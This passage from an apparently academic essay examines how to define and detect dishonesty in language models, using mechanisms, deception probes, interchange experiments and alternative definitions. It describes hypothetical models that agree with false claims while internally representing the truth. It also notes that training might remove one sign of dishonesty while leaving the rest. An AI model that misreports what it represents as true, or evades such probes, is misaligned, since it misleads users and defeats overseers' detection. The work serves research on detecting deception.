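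Even if Williams and colleagues are right, the role of interests doesn't make a definition arbitrary. A definition is arbitrary if no finding could count against it. Our interests determine which question we ask about the poverty rate, but they don't determine whether silencing a component makes the model give the true figure. Searle went further than Craver. He held that observers assign computational states to physical objects and never discover them. Yet he thought that defining computation to require causal relations between program states could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar.

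Choosing interests after seeing the results can still make a definition arbitrary. A developer whose model failed a test could redefine "dishonesty" to exclude the mechanism responsible. To prevent this, researchers should specify the behaviour, the purpose and the limits on the map before they test the model.

### A rule for new mechanisms

If producing the right behaviour is enough to put a new mechanism on an open-ended list, the functional definition is doing all the work. The criteria suggest a stricter rule. A newly found mechanism $M$ may join the list for a property $F$ if it meets three conditions:

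1. $M$ gives the system the property $F$ according to the functional definition.
2. $M$ fits a description of internal organization that the mechanisms already on the list also fit. Researchers must write this description before they examine $M$, and the map they use must stay within limits they set in advance.
3. The description implies something about the new system that the functional definition does not, and experiments confirm it.

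The second and third conditions are what entitle $M$ to join, apart from the behaviour itself.

For misreporting, the description could be that the model has a state that differs between true and false claims, and that a later stage stops this state from affecting the answer. Suppose researchers find a new model that agrees with false claims, and suspect such a stage in it. They can copy in the state from a true or a false claim, with the stage active or silenced. The description predicts these answers to a user who says that the capital of Australia is Sydney:

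| State copied in from | Stage active | Stage silenced |
|---|---|---|
| A true claim | The model agrees | The model agrees |
| A false claim | The model agrees | The model corrects the user |

If the experiments confirm all four predictions for many different claims, researchers can add the mechanism to the list, even if it uses different attention heads from every earlier example. They should also fit the same type of map to a copy of the model with random weights. If the predictions hold for 92% of swaps in the trained model and 55% in the random copy, the match probably reflects something the model learned. If the random copy reaches 90%, the map itself probably produces most of the match.

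Matching, the process that fits an answer to what the user wants to hear, doesn't belong on this list because it involves no detected falsehood for a later stage to block. The broader description "the answer does not depend on what the model represents as true" covers both mechanisms, but it doesn't meet the third condition because it only restates how both models fail the functional definition of honesty. If "dishonesty" covers both misreporting and indifference, it needs two lists of mechanisms.

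A model that lies through a mechanism not on the list is still dishonest according to the functional definition. The rule only implies that researchers shouldn't expect their findings about the listed mechanisms to apply to it.

Under this rule, the least arbitrary disjunctions are also the ones we need least for defining a property. Mechanisms that satisfy the rule share an internal description, which could replace the disjunction in the definition. The list of mechanisms would then be a record of known examples.

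The description must make demanding predictions. For goal-directedness, "the system has an editable state that determines where it ends up" is too loose, because it would admit the thermostat along with the maze network. Proving that any competent agent must contain a model of its environment doesn't solve the problem. Several theorems of roughly this type exist, and Geiger and colleagues compare them with Sutter and colleagues' result. The theorems put no limit on the map, so they don't show how the agent stores such a model or whether it represents anything.

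### "Dishonest when probe A or probe B fires"

Suppose a company trains probe A on lies told to please users and probe B on lies told to hide mistakes, then defines a model as dishonest when either probe gives a high score. The definition is easy to apply, and each probe uses a simple map because it is linear.

More basically, it fails because a probe's accuracy supports only the first of three conditions that Geiger and colleagues take from Harding for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. To test the second condition, the company would have to change the signal that each probe reads and see whether the model stopped lying. If it didn't, the probe would be detecting something that accompanies lies but doesn't cause them.

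The third condition is impossible to meet if the probes define dishonesty. Natarajan and colleagues found that a deception probe flagged a truthful answer about the Boeing 737 MAX. We would call this a false alarm, but under the company's definition the model was dishonest because the probe fired. Likewise, a lie that no probe flagged would not count as dishonest. Geiger and colleagues describe a similar problem with algorithms. If researchers adjust an algorithm to fit every mistake a network makes, the network follows it perfectly and nothing counts as a mistake anymore. To recognize errors, they have to prefer a simpler algorithm that the network follows imperfectly.

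Adding probes makes the definition more flexible, just as a more complex map does. If the company trained a new probe for every lie that the existing ones missed, its definition might fit every known lie without identifying new ones. So the company should test the pair on types of lies that neither probe was trained on, and on honest answers that mention deception. The rule for adding mechanisms would then require evidence that the two signals have a similar function inside the model. If they don't, the probes are still useful, but as detectors for different problems.

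A better statement would be that a high score from either probe is evidence of dishonesty. The company could then measure each probe's errors and replace either probe without changing what "dishonest" means. It would also avoid judging the whole model by one high score.

### Four alternatives to the disjunction

A definition should also help when researchers find a model that agrees with false claims through an unfamiliar mechanism. The main alternatives to a disjunctive definition treat this case differently.

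| Approach | Is the new model dishonest? |
|---|---|
| A functional definition with limits on realizers | Yes, if tests show that its assertions don't depend on what it represents as true |
| A cluster definition | Yes, if it has enough of the typical features of dishonesty |
| A separate definition for each model | Undecided until researchers have studied this model |
| No general term | The question doesn't arise, but the model may be misreporting or indifferent |

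A functional definition with limits on realizers keeps the working definition of honesty but restricts which mechanisms can satisfy it. For example, researchers might have to use a simple map to identify the internal state that represents what a model takes to be true, then show by interchange interventions that its assertions depend on that state. This would exclude a lookup table of true answers, however honest it seemed. The definition covers new model designs without a new list of mechanisms, and it allows for probes being wrong. However, it leaves the meaning of "represents as true" unsettled, and an honest model that stores facts in an unusual way could fail the tests.

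A cluster definition in Boyd's style would list typical features of dishonesty, such as contradicting the answers the model gives to neutral questions, changing its claims according to what the listener already believes, and leaving its real reasons out of its written reasoning. No single feature would be necessary. This suits a property with unclear borders, but someone has to decide how many features are enough. More seriously, the features are useful only while something keeps them occurring together. If developers trained a model to give consistent answers to neutral questions, they might remove one sign of dishonesty and leave the rest intact.

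Separate definitions for each model follow Kim's local identities. They have the best experimental support because researchers can test each definition on the set of weights it describes. But further training may make a definition out of date, and a regulator would also need a general definition to compare two companies' models.

Finally, researchers could drop the general term and report only narrower properties, such as misreporting, indifference to truth and evasion. Findings about misreporting are more likely to carry over to new cases of misreporting than to dishonesty in general, so narrower reporting would improve many papers. But it would leave researchers without a word for undiscovered forms of deception, which are what safety teams most need to look for. People who rely on a model's answers also want to know whether it is honest, whichever mechanism might mislead them.

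These approaches can work together because they don't all have to be definitions. The functional definition with limits is the best candidate for the meaning of "honest", since it is the only one that both covers unfamiliar mechanisms and requires evidence from inside the model. Developers can use local accounts to decide which components to monitor in a particular model, and researchers can use the narrower terms to report which kind of dishonesty they found.
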